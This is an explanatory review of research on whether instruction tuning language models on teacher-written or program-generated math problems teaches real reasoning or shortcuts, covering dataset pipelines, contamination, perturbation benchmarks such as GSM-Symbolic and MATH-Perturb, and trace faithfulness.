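# Whether Instruction Tuning on Synthetic Data Teaches Reasoning or Shortcuts

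## What does training on synthetic problems involve, and what counts as reasoning?

Instruction tuning on synthetic data trains a language model on exercises that another model or a computer program has written. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its first and longest stage of training, on web pages, books and code, produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on questions paired with responses, and it learns to reproduce the responses token by token. SFT is also called instruction tuning when each pair consists of an instruction and a response. People can write these pairs, but worked solutions take them a long time, so in mathematics developers often have a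 strong model, the teacher, write the solutions for a weaker one, the student.

Student models trained this way usually score higher on mathematics tests, but researchers disagree about what the models have learned. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the experiments and describes two camps. One holds that supervised fine-tuning mostly changes the format and manner of a model's answers, and the other holds that it enlarges the set of problems the model can solve.

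### How developers make a synthetic mathematics set

In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of one such pipeline at the chip company NVIDIA. Their seed problems were about 7,400 grade-school word problems from the training portion of GSM8K, a public collection, and about as many competition problems from another collection, MATH. Their teacher was Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). To get new questions, they showed the teacher five examples of a problem paired with a rewritten version, then gave it a seed problem and asked for another like it. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each; in the rewritten version, Aiden has $35 and buys eight pencils at $2 each and a notebook for $5.

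The teacher then wrote 32 solutions to each new question. For seed problems, the correct answer is known, so the team kept only solutions that reached it. New questions have no answer key, so the team treated the most common final answer among the 32 solutions as correct. Requiring more solutions to agree lowered a student's accuracy on held-out MATH problems, from 50.1% with no minimum to 42.0% when at least 24 of the 32 had to match. The stricter rule also shrank the training set from 381,000 pairs to 160,000.

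That comparison mixes two effects, cleaner answers and fewer problems. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) separated them by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on up to 150,000 problems that a Qwen2.5 model had written. Keeping only the 45,000 problems on which three sampled solutions agreed gave an average score of 69.7% on GSM8K and MATH. Keeping all 150,000 gave 73.0% or 73.7%, depending on how the team picked the solution. When the team cut every filtered set to 45,000 problems, training on any of the six gave between 69.1% and 69.8%. When selecting from a fixed pool of generated problems, the number kept therefore mattered more than certainty about their answers.

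The finished OpenMathInstruct-2 set contains 14 million question-solution pairs covering about 600,000 unique questions. After SFT on it, Llama-3.1-8B-Base scored 67.8% on the MATH test, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 51.9%. Because both models were fine-tuned, the 15.9-point gap compares two fine-tuning recipes and doesn't measure the effect of SFT on the base model. The test is also in distribution (its problems are of the same kind as the training problems), because the seeds came from the training half of the same collection. On Omni-MATH, a competition set that appeared after training finished, the OpenMathInstruct-2 model scored 22.0% and Meta's scored 12.7%, so part of the advantage extended beyond the seed collections.

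These results come from 2024 models and are now dated. The fine-tuned 8B model solved 3 of the 30 problems on that year's AIME, an American school competition. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 87.6% on the 2026 AIME for a 7B model before its final fine-tuning. The datasets have also grown. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, kept the answer filter but used much longer solutions, 7.5 million of them at up to 128,000 tokens each, to 347,000 problems from online forums. The K2 Team had two teacher models solve about 250 million problems and used the results, about 1.2 trillion tokens, in the first stage of training. They did not check the solutions against reference answers, arguing that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps.

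A base model from 2024 was probably trained on few solutions of this sort, while a base model like K2-Horizon was trained on an enormous number. Experiments that compare a model before and after SFT therefore no longer compare a model without synthetic data to one with it.

### Problems that a program writes

A program can also write the problems. *RLVE* (2025) describes the usual design as three parts: a text template, a generator that fills it with random values, and a verifier that checks an answer. In its sorting task, the generator draws an array of numbers, and a difficulty setting makes the array longer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) collects many such generators, with the same automatic checking. A simpler arithmetic generator in *PaCoRe* (2026) draws two whole numbers between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup>, picks one of four operations, and inserts all three into a sentence.

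When a program generates the problems, the experimenter who wrote it knows exactly which features determine each answer and can change one while holding the others fixed. No one knows this about problems rewritten by a teacher model, because their answers are chosen by vote and their wording may correlate with their structure in ways no one has documented. Controlled experiments on reasoning therefore tend to use program-generated problems, while large training sets mix both kinds.

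Generating problems with programs limits their variety. More than 80% of the K2 problems came from programs, and the K2 Team thought the collection could be much more diverse. When they looked for their hardest problems by length of solution, most involved testing whether a large number is prime or finding its factors. Such problems made up 4% of the set but between 59% and 70% of the solutions that exceeded the length limit. To avoid this sameness, *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generators that vary a problem's logical form or expression tree as well as its wording and numbers.

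The problems and solutions in a synthetic dataset can come from different sources. In the K2 set, programs generated most of the problems and models generated all of the solutions, so an exactly specified problem can still have a faulty derivation.

### What the training rewards

In SFT the model adjusts its parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a single training pair, the standard form that Yu and colleagues give comes to:

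$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Here *x* is the problem and *y* is the training response, which consists of the written steps followed by the final answer and is *T* tokens long. The term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with parameters *θ*, assigns to token *y<sub>t</sub>* given the problem and the response's earlier tokens. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs in the training set. A token that the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

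The loss rewards predicting what the teacher wrote next. It contains no term for whether the answer is correct or whether one step follows from another. All tokens are weighted equally, and in the solution format that Toshniwal and colleagues settled on, a solution averaged 237 tokens, only a handful of which were the answer. The loss gives no credit for a correct solution by a different route unless that solution is also in the training set. This is one reason the recipe in *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) keeps several teacher solutions to each problem.

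Minimising this loss over long solutions does not guarantee that a model learns the real mechanics of problem-solving instead of surface correlations, although Yu and colleagues write that it forces the model to do so. If a superficial rule predicts the teacher's tokens as well as the proper method does, the two have the same loss, and other factors, such as the network's design and its earlier training, determine which one the model learns.

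Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own complete solutions, called rollouts, instead of a teacher's text. A checker scores each rollout's final answer, and training makes the model more likely to write the text of the rollouts whose answers were correct. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches more transferable skills than SFT.

### Reasoning and shortcuts

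There is no agreed definition of reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviewed the definitions in influential papers on language models and found the word's meaning not at all clear. For experiments, the useful definition is operational. A model reasons about a class of problems if it follows a procedure whose answers depend on the features that determine the correct answer and therefore remain correct across the class. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses the same idea when it treats insensitivity to surface changes as a mark of reasoning. So does *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), in which reasoning should transfer between problems with the same deep structure but different surfaces.

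A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution by using a feature that does not determine the answer. Suppose every training problem has the same layout as the bagel problem. One student learns to work out what the person spent and subtract it from what they had, while another learns the shortcut of taking the first number in the text and subtracting the product of the next two.

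| Problem | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olivia has $23. She buys five bagels at $3 each. How much does she have left? | 8 | 8 |
| Tom has $50. He buys six pens at $4 each. How much does he have left? | 26 | 26 |
| Bagels cost $3 each. Olivia, who has $23, buys five. How much does she have left? | 8 | −112 |
| Olivia has $23 left after buying five bagels at $3 each. How much did she have at first? | 38 | 8 |
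| Aiden has $35. He buys eight pencils at $2 each and a notebook for $5. How much does he have left? | 14 | 19 |

Both students score 100% on a test made of problems like the first two, and they would write the same steps, 5 × 3 = 15 and then 23 − 15 = 8. Only the problems in the lower rows show the difference between them. Those problems are out of distribution because they differ from the training problems in a stated way. Researchers call testing with a controlled change like this a perturbation test.

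*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general argument with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so at least three features could separate them: shape, number of white pixels, and position. The network learned position. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. No number of test pictures with the original layout could have revealed this, and more training data of the same kind would not have prevented it. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets still allow many shortcuts.

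The last row of the table is the rewritten problem from the OpenMathInstruct-2 prompt. The three-number rule fails on rewrites like this one, so a student trained on enough of them would have to learn a better method. Synthetic data can therefore remove a shortcut or introduce one, depending on which features the rewriting varies and which it leaves fixed.

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning more strictly, as a process of exact rule application. They point out that a correct answer does not show that this process took place, since memory or a lucky guess could also have produced it. They call a system that behaves like a reasoner without a valid internal process a "reasoning zombie". A perfect zombie would behave like a reasoner in all circumstances and pass every behavioural test, which is a fair objection to any operational definition. But they also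 hold that perfect zombies are purely theoretical and that tests can often catch imperfect ones, in practice by finding a problem on which their answers break down. The two definitions differ more over a model that uses the right method but makes an arithmetic error one time in fifty. Under exact rule application, the model is not reasoning when it makes the error. Under the operational definition, it has a sound procedure that it carries out unreliably, which seems a better description of a system that draws its tokens at random from a probability distribution.

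In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) instead require reasoning to involve a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what has been found so far. By that standard, the bagel problem requires hardly any reasoning, because its two steps are fixed. In their view, success on easy word problems is weak evidence of reasoning, even if a model solves many variants.

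### Contamination

All of this assumes that the test problems are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. It is hard to detect in synthetic data because the teacher model can reword a test problem that it saw in its own training. For example, one MATH test question asks how many ways six people can sit around a table if Fred and Gwen insist on sitting opposite each other. Toshniwal and colleagues found the same question among their synthetic ones, with Alice and Bob in place of Fred and Gwen. A search for shared strings of words misses such a pair, so the researchers found the five test questions most similar to each synthetic question and had the teacher model judge whether any was a paraphrase. This removed about 50,000 of 569,000 questions.

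Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a milder condition, task contamination, in which a model has seen many problems of the test's type but none of the test's own questions. They suggest that someone who has seen three word problems may have to think about the fourth, while someone who has seen 10,000 can do the next from habit. A model trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, whose 600,000 questions were generated from about 15,000 seed questions, is clearly in the latter position. But practice does not by itself rule out reasoning in the operational sense, and a training question that closely resembles a test question may not reveal its answer. One MATH test question asks how many ways the letters of GAMMAS can be arranged, and the synthetic set contains the same question about DETAIL. DETAIL has six different letters and 720 arrangements. GAMMAS repeats two of its letters and has 180, so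 a model that had learned only to take the factorial of the word's length would get it wrong.

### Right answers, valid steps and faithful steps

A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its answer. It is called a trace when someone trains on it or checks it line by line. Whether the answer is right, whether the steps are valid, and whether the steps are faithful are three separate questions, but people often conflate them by treating a good-looking trace as proof of reasoning.

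A trace is valid if its steps form a correct derivation of the answer from the problem. Nwadike and colleagues require each step to be correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. An invalid trace can still reach the right answer. Toshniwal and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which they had tried out as a teacher. Asked for the probability that two eight-sided dice total 15, the model correctly counts 64 outcomes. It then lists the two ways of making 15 as 3 + 12 and 4 + 11, although an eight-sided die has no 11 or 12, and arrives at 2/64, or 1/32. This answer is correct because there are two ways to make 15, 7 + 8 and 8 + 7.

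An answer filter would accept this solution. Automatic judges flagged 6% to 12% of the large teacher's correct-answer solutions as flawed, and 45% to 67% of the small model's. The judges were imprecise, and when the team read 20 of the flagged solutions by hand, only about 60% were actually flawed. Newer pipelines do a little more checking. The VibeThinker-3B recipe also discards traces with evidently invalid steps. For *MathShikkha* (2026), a set of 1,436 problems in Bangla with solutions by GPT-5.4, researchers read a sample of the steps by hand but did not formally verify them.

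A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not its mathematics is correct. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If someone alters the bagel solution to read 5 × 3 = 16, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 7. If it still answers 8, the answer may not have come from the written steps, although the model may also have corrected the error without writing the correction.

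A model's written reasoning can be valid but unfaithful. For example, a model that has memorized the answer to a contaminated problem can write a correct derivation that played no part in producing the answer. Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model subtracts in the wrong order and writes down that it did. SFT adds another reason for caution about faithfulness, because the student learns to reproduce steps that another system wrote, and the loss doesn't require the student's own computation to follow them.

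## Do the gains survive when the test problems are changed?

Most reported gains from synthetic data come from tests whose problems closely resemble the training problems, and such tests can't show whether a model learned a sound method or a shortcut. Since 2024, researchers have therefore altered the standard mathematics tests in increasingly demanding ways. They have written new problems of the same kind, swapped names and numbers, inserted irrelevant clauses, joined two problems, and edited problems so that the original method no longer works.

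If a model's score falls after such a change, either the change removed something that had been helping it or the new problems are harder. Most of these tests compare finished models, whose developers used different data and different mixtures of SFT and RL, so the tests rarely show which stage of training made a model fragile. The most direct evidence about synthetic data comes from two experiments in which the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves.

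### New problems of the same kind

A model that has memorised test answers should do worse on new problems of equal difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 such problems without using language models. The set, GSM1k, resembles GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and must sell them at $44 each to make a $24 profit.

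The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team at the data company Scale AI checked this. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two old language models that could not have seen GSM8K in training also scored about the same on both sets.

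The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic training text, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and so did most of Mistral's models. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed almost no drop. Even the models that dropped kept most of their ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

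Contamination explains only part of these drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they have seen. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions relatively low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that graded its steps, and the team suspects that information about the correct solutions leaked through this grader. Developers can also overfit to a test without leaking it, by collecting training data that resembles it or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

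GSM1k is a good test for memorised answers but a weak test for shortcuts, because its writers worked from GSM8K examples. A rule that exploits the usual layout of a GSM8K problem will often work on GSM1k too.

### New names and numbers, and an irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In one original question, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The model must find the number of balls, which is 14. The template varies the name, the relative and all the numbers but keeps the solution method the same.

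The team, mostly Apple researchers, also made a version called GSM-NoOp, in which they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

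| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral-7B (specialised in mathematics) | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
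| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names did not lower accuracy. Gemma2-9B scored 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers, and 79.1% with both.

Sampling noise makes the smaller drops in the middle column hard to interpret. The team tested whether each model's average over the 50 versions differed from its original score, treating that score as exact. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, and many models' scores on single sets varied by about three points either side of their average. By the same test, o1-mini's improvement from 93% to 94.5% was also statistically significant. Gemma2-9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the new versions, which is unlikely to be chance, but Phi-3.5-mini's is only 1.7 above. Most of the 25 models did better on the original questions, but they all answered the same 100, so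 the pattern could also arise if the original numbers were slightly easier.

The new versions have more three-digit answers than the originals. When the team tested only arithmetic, Gemma2-9B was at least 98.6% accurate on answers of up to three digits. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain part of its eight-point drop, but probably not all of it.

The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large for noise or arithmetic to explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems containing only the information needed, and so learned to turn every statement into an operation. That is a shortcut in the sense used here, because using every number gives right answers as long as every number matters. Some of the added clauses are ambiguous, though. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and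 a careful person might also leave out the donated items. The drop therefore overstates how often the models misused a plainly irrelevant fact.

The team also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on program-generated problems. In one of the original questions, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version has one extra clause, which adds a third rate after 25 minutes. The hardest version has a second extra clause, a 25% discount on bills over $10. The model trained for up to five passes on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, generated from 50 templates that did not appear in the test. Its accuracy improved slightly on new problems with one extra clause and fell on problems with two.

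Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that more training data of this kind will not improve reasoning, which is a lot to infer from one small model trained on 50 templates. With so few templates, the model could do well on its training problems without learning a method that works at any length. Other researchers have trained models on far more varied synthetic problems and tested them on longer ones.

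### Two problems in a chain

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could combine skills they already had. They joined GSM8K test questions into 1,200 pairs, in which the answer to the first question is a number, X, in the second. In one pair, the first question asks how many female Scottish unicorns there are if a third of 27 unicorns are in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female. The answer is 6, which becomes X. The second question asks for the size of Timothy's locker if Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches and is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's. The answer is 48 cubic inches.

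Pairs are harder than single questions even for a perfectly consistent solver, because there are two chances to go wrong. The team allowed for this with what they call the reasoning gap:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{pair}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

Here *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are a model's accuracies on the first and second questions when it answers them separately, and *S*<sub>pair</sub> is its accuracy on the pairs. A model that solves 90% of each set of questions should solve 81% of the pairs. If it solves 61%, its gap is 20 points.

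GPT-4o fell 1.1 points short of its expected score, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini fell 14.2 points short. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, the gap was 4.9 points at 70 billion parameters and 27.5 at 8 billion. Two 7B models trained heavily on synthetic mathematics solutions, NuminaMath-7B-CoT and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had gaps of 12.1 and 21.9 points, while the 72B version of the Qwen model had a gap of 2.6. In these comparisons, a model's size mattered more than whether it specialised in mathematics. The 7B Qwen model solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of these pairs of grade-school questions.

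The longer prompt does not seem to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. When four models were given the second question with an unrelated question in front of it, their accuracy hardly changed. It dropped when the second question depended on the first, even when the model had answered the first correctly. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, because most models did about as well on the second questions, which had new numbers, as on the original GSM8K questions.

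Hosseini and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. If a model's accuracy on single questions rises from 50% to 75%, its expected accuracy on pairs rises from 25% to 56%, so a real improvement should usually be larger on the pairs. Instruction tuning raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 22.8 points on GSM8K but only 4.8 on the pairs. It raised Gemma2-27B's by 15.2 points on GSM8K and 17.2 on the pairs. The small and large Llama 3 models differed in the same way, but in the Mistral family the larger model also gained less on the pairs than on GSM8K. The models' developers produced the tuned versions and trained them on much more than grade-school mathematics.

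The team's own fine-tuning experiment is easier to interpret. They trained the base version of Gemma2-27B on the GSM8K training questions, once with the dataset's human-written solutions and once with synthetic ones. To produce the synthetic solutions, they showed the same base model eight worked examples, had it write ten solutions to every training question, and kept those that reached the correct answer. They tested each version after 50, 100 and 400 training steps, both on ordinary GSM8K test questions and on the pairs.

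With either kind of solution, accuracy on the pairs rose during the first 100 steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on ordinary test questions rose throughout. Training for longer than 400 steps improved neither score. Hosseini and colleagues call this task-specific overfitting. The model was still improving on single GSM8K questions outside its training set, so it had not just memorised its training answers, but it was getting worse at using the same arithmetic in a different arrangement. A developer who watched only the GSM8K score would have kept the 400-step version and missed the drop in accuracy on the pairs.

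Training on the synthetic solutions generally gave higher accuracy on both tests than training on the human ones, so the overfitting came from prolonged training on a narrow set of questions, regardless of who wrote the solutions. The team suspects that the enormous synthetic datasets used for small models have a similar effect. This experiment can't settle that, because it used one 27B model and about 7,500 questions, which were much less varied than those in the large datasets. A less worrying explanation for the drop is that, after 400 steps of answering one question and stopping, the model may have become worse at following a two-part prompt but not at mathematics.

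### Small edits that make the old method fail

In all the tests described so far, the familiar method still works on each question or each half of a pair. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes problems where it fails. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, making two versions of each. The simple edit changes the answer but keeps the method, while the hard edit looks about as small but makes the original method fail.

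In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 sit in consecutive seats, so the probability that the three sit together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

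The 279 problems came from both the training and test portions of MATH. Developers can train on the training problems but should not train on the test problems, so the two are worth separating. Developers trained the first four models in the table partly or wholly on solutions that other models wrote or rewrote.

| Model | Training portion: original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Test portion: original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
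|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51% | 45% | 19% | 33% | 34% | 15% |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12% | 17% | 10% | 15% | 19% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59% | 50% | 30% | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 35% | 11% | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 61% | 38% | 64% | 63% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 93% | 79% | 95% | 97% | 77% |

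MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of memorisation. Its developers fine-tuned it on rewritten versions of the GSM8K and MATH training problems. It solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% after annotators made a simple edit, which is about its accuracy on new problems. Little of what it had learned carried over to other problems of the same difficulty. NuminaMath-7B-CoT also lost some accuracy on edited training problems, but it could solve new ones, and simple edits to the test problems did not lower its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math's four-point drop on edited test problems is five problems out of 115, which is within the noise, and there is separate evidence that the training data for Qwen2.5 models included MATH test problems.

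Every model did worse on the hard edits than on the originals, but the drops alone don't show how much the models relied on shortcuts. The annotators deliberately made problems that need deeper mathematics, so a model that used no shortcuts would also lose accuracy. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning the model ignored the changed condition or applied the old technique without checking whether it still fitted. These percentages are rough because the samples were small, but they suggest that most of the errors were ordinary ones, such as missed cases and faulty algebra.

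The team then put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. This helped nearly every model on the simple edits. On the hard edits it fixed some errors but caused others, because models followed the example where it no longer applied. The net gain for most models was under five points. Huang and colleagues predict, but did not test, that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would do similar damage. The decline that Hosseini's team saw in Gemma2-27B fits this prediction.

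### Base models beside their tuned versions

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues at the Abu Dhabi company M42, January 2026) compared eight pairs of open models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, ranging from 600 million to a trillion parameters. The researchers gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

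On GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, the larger base models did slightly better than their tuned versions. Llama3-70B scored 95.4% untuned and 91.5% tuned, and Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, scored 97.9% and 95.8%. Without worked examples, the differences grew to more than 30 points. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, tuning helped the small models a lot, raising the 3B Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, but made little consistent difference to the largest models.

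The result without worked examples is probably an artefact rather than evidence that tuning damages reasoning. Tuned Kimi-K2 solved only about 68% of the grade-school problems without worked examples, but it solved 94.2% of the much harder problems in MATH-500. The prompt or the way its answers were read is a likelier cause than poor arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues found that the choice of grading program matters. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one grader and 0.8 points higher with another.

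The base and tuned models also generated their attempts differently. The base models began each attempt with a different first token and then always chose the most probable continuation, while the tuned models sampled all their tokens at random. The base models' method makes the attempts more varied, which helps when the score counts the best of 20. This matters especially on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, where the base model did better in six of the eight pairs. Kimi-K2's base version led by 28 points on diagnostic scores but trailed by 11 on laboratory calculations. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, so varied guesses can easily include the right one, whereas a laboratory value is hard to guess. Two of the six wins are also doubtful, since the table gives two different 3B base models identical scores in six of seven categories.

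Tuned Kimi-K2 scored 76.3% on the hard edits from MATH-Perturb, against 94.2% on MATH-500. Munjal and colleagues read this as a sign of memorisation. But MATH-500 includes easy problems, while Huang's annotators started from the hardest ones, so the two sets would differ in difficulty even without any edits. The fair comparison is with the 279 problems before they were edited. The study gives good reason to doubt that instruction tuning always helps large models, but much weaker evidence about whether it teaches shortcuts. Munjal and colleagues do not say which part of the tuning caused the differences.

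### Current models

Most of the scores above are now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two signs of recent progress, AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Memorised solutions cannot explain results on open problems, but these results do not isolate what SFT on synthetic problems contributes. The same Google researchers tested how reliably 18 current models solve problems that people find easy.

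Their test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has one prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. More than half of the prompts include an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Other prompts are purely symbolic, such as sorting a list or reversing a string. The team ran every prompt six times and used the results to estimate a model's chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

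| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematical and symbolic families only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

The middle column is bound to be lower than the first. A model that made independent errors on 2% of its answers would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always failed. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts that it failed only sometimes. The second half is run-to-run noise, which a single-try score can't distinguish from sensitivity to wording.

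On mathematical and symbolic tasks, the best current models are almost unaffected by this kind of surface change. The remaining errors are mostly visual, with Kelly and colleagues attributing 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image. They chose prompts that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the scores understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions. A variant with the same logic can still be harder. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three prompts.

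Models still make the error that Huang's team found in 2025, but less often. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Models were also much less consistent when they reasoned briefly. With its reasoning setting on low, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per prompt instead of 6,616. Its chance of getting all 16 answers right in a mathematical or symbolic problem family fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, compared with a drop of only 3 percentage points on vision tasks.

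## How much of the gain comes from learning the expected format?

Testing a model on altered problems can show whether its gains carry over, but not where they came from. A base model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, but when given a question, it may continue with more questions, answer without working through the problem, or keep generating text after it has finished the answer. SFT on worked solutions corrects these behaviors. If that is most of what SFT does, a higher score mainly reveals ability the model already had, and the training taught it neither a new procedure nor a shortcut.

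### Ten worked examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, tested this idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. For each test, they chose just ten problems of the same kind and trained the model on worked solutions to them for 20 passes. The solutions came from Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model.

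The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 54.2% to 81.2%, two points below the teacher's 83.2%. Five repeats with different sets of ten solutions averaged 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the choice of examples hardly mattered. Ten solutions can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 other competition problems, so the base model must already have had most of the ability needed to reach the new score.

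The team then damaged the ten examples in several ways.

| Ten training examples | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct worked solutions | 81.2% | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 79.2% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with disrupted steps | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled text | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4% | 46.7% |
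| Answers without any steps | 16.8% | 8.3% |

Training on wrong answers lowered the model's MATH-500 score by only two points. Training on bare answers left the model far worse than no training, presumably because it learned to answer without working through the problem. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from imitating the form of a step-by-step solution.

The mismatched solutions don't fit that conclusion. Their format was intact, with well-structured steps, but the steps did not match the final answer. If format were enough, they should have worked about as well as the solutions with wrong answers and better than the garbled ones. They worked worse than both, and on MATH-500 the model trained on them did worse than the base model. Yang and colleagues correctly stress that training on mismatched solutions still improved on the base model on average, but the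 ranking suggests that the parts of a solution also have to match each other.

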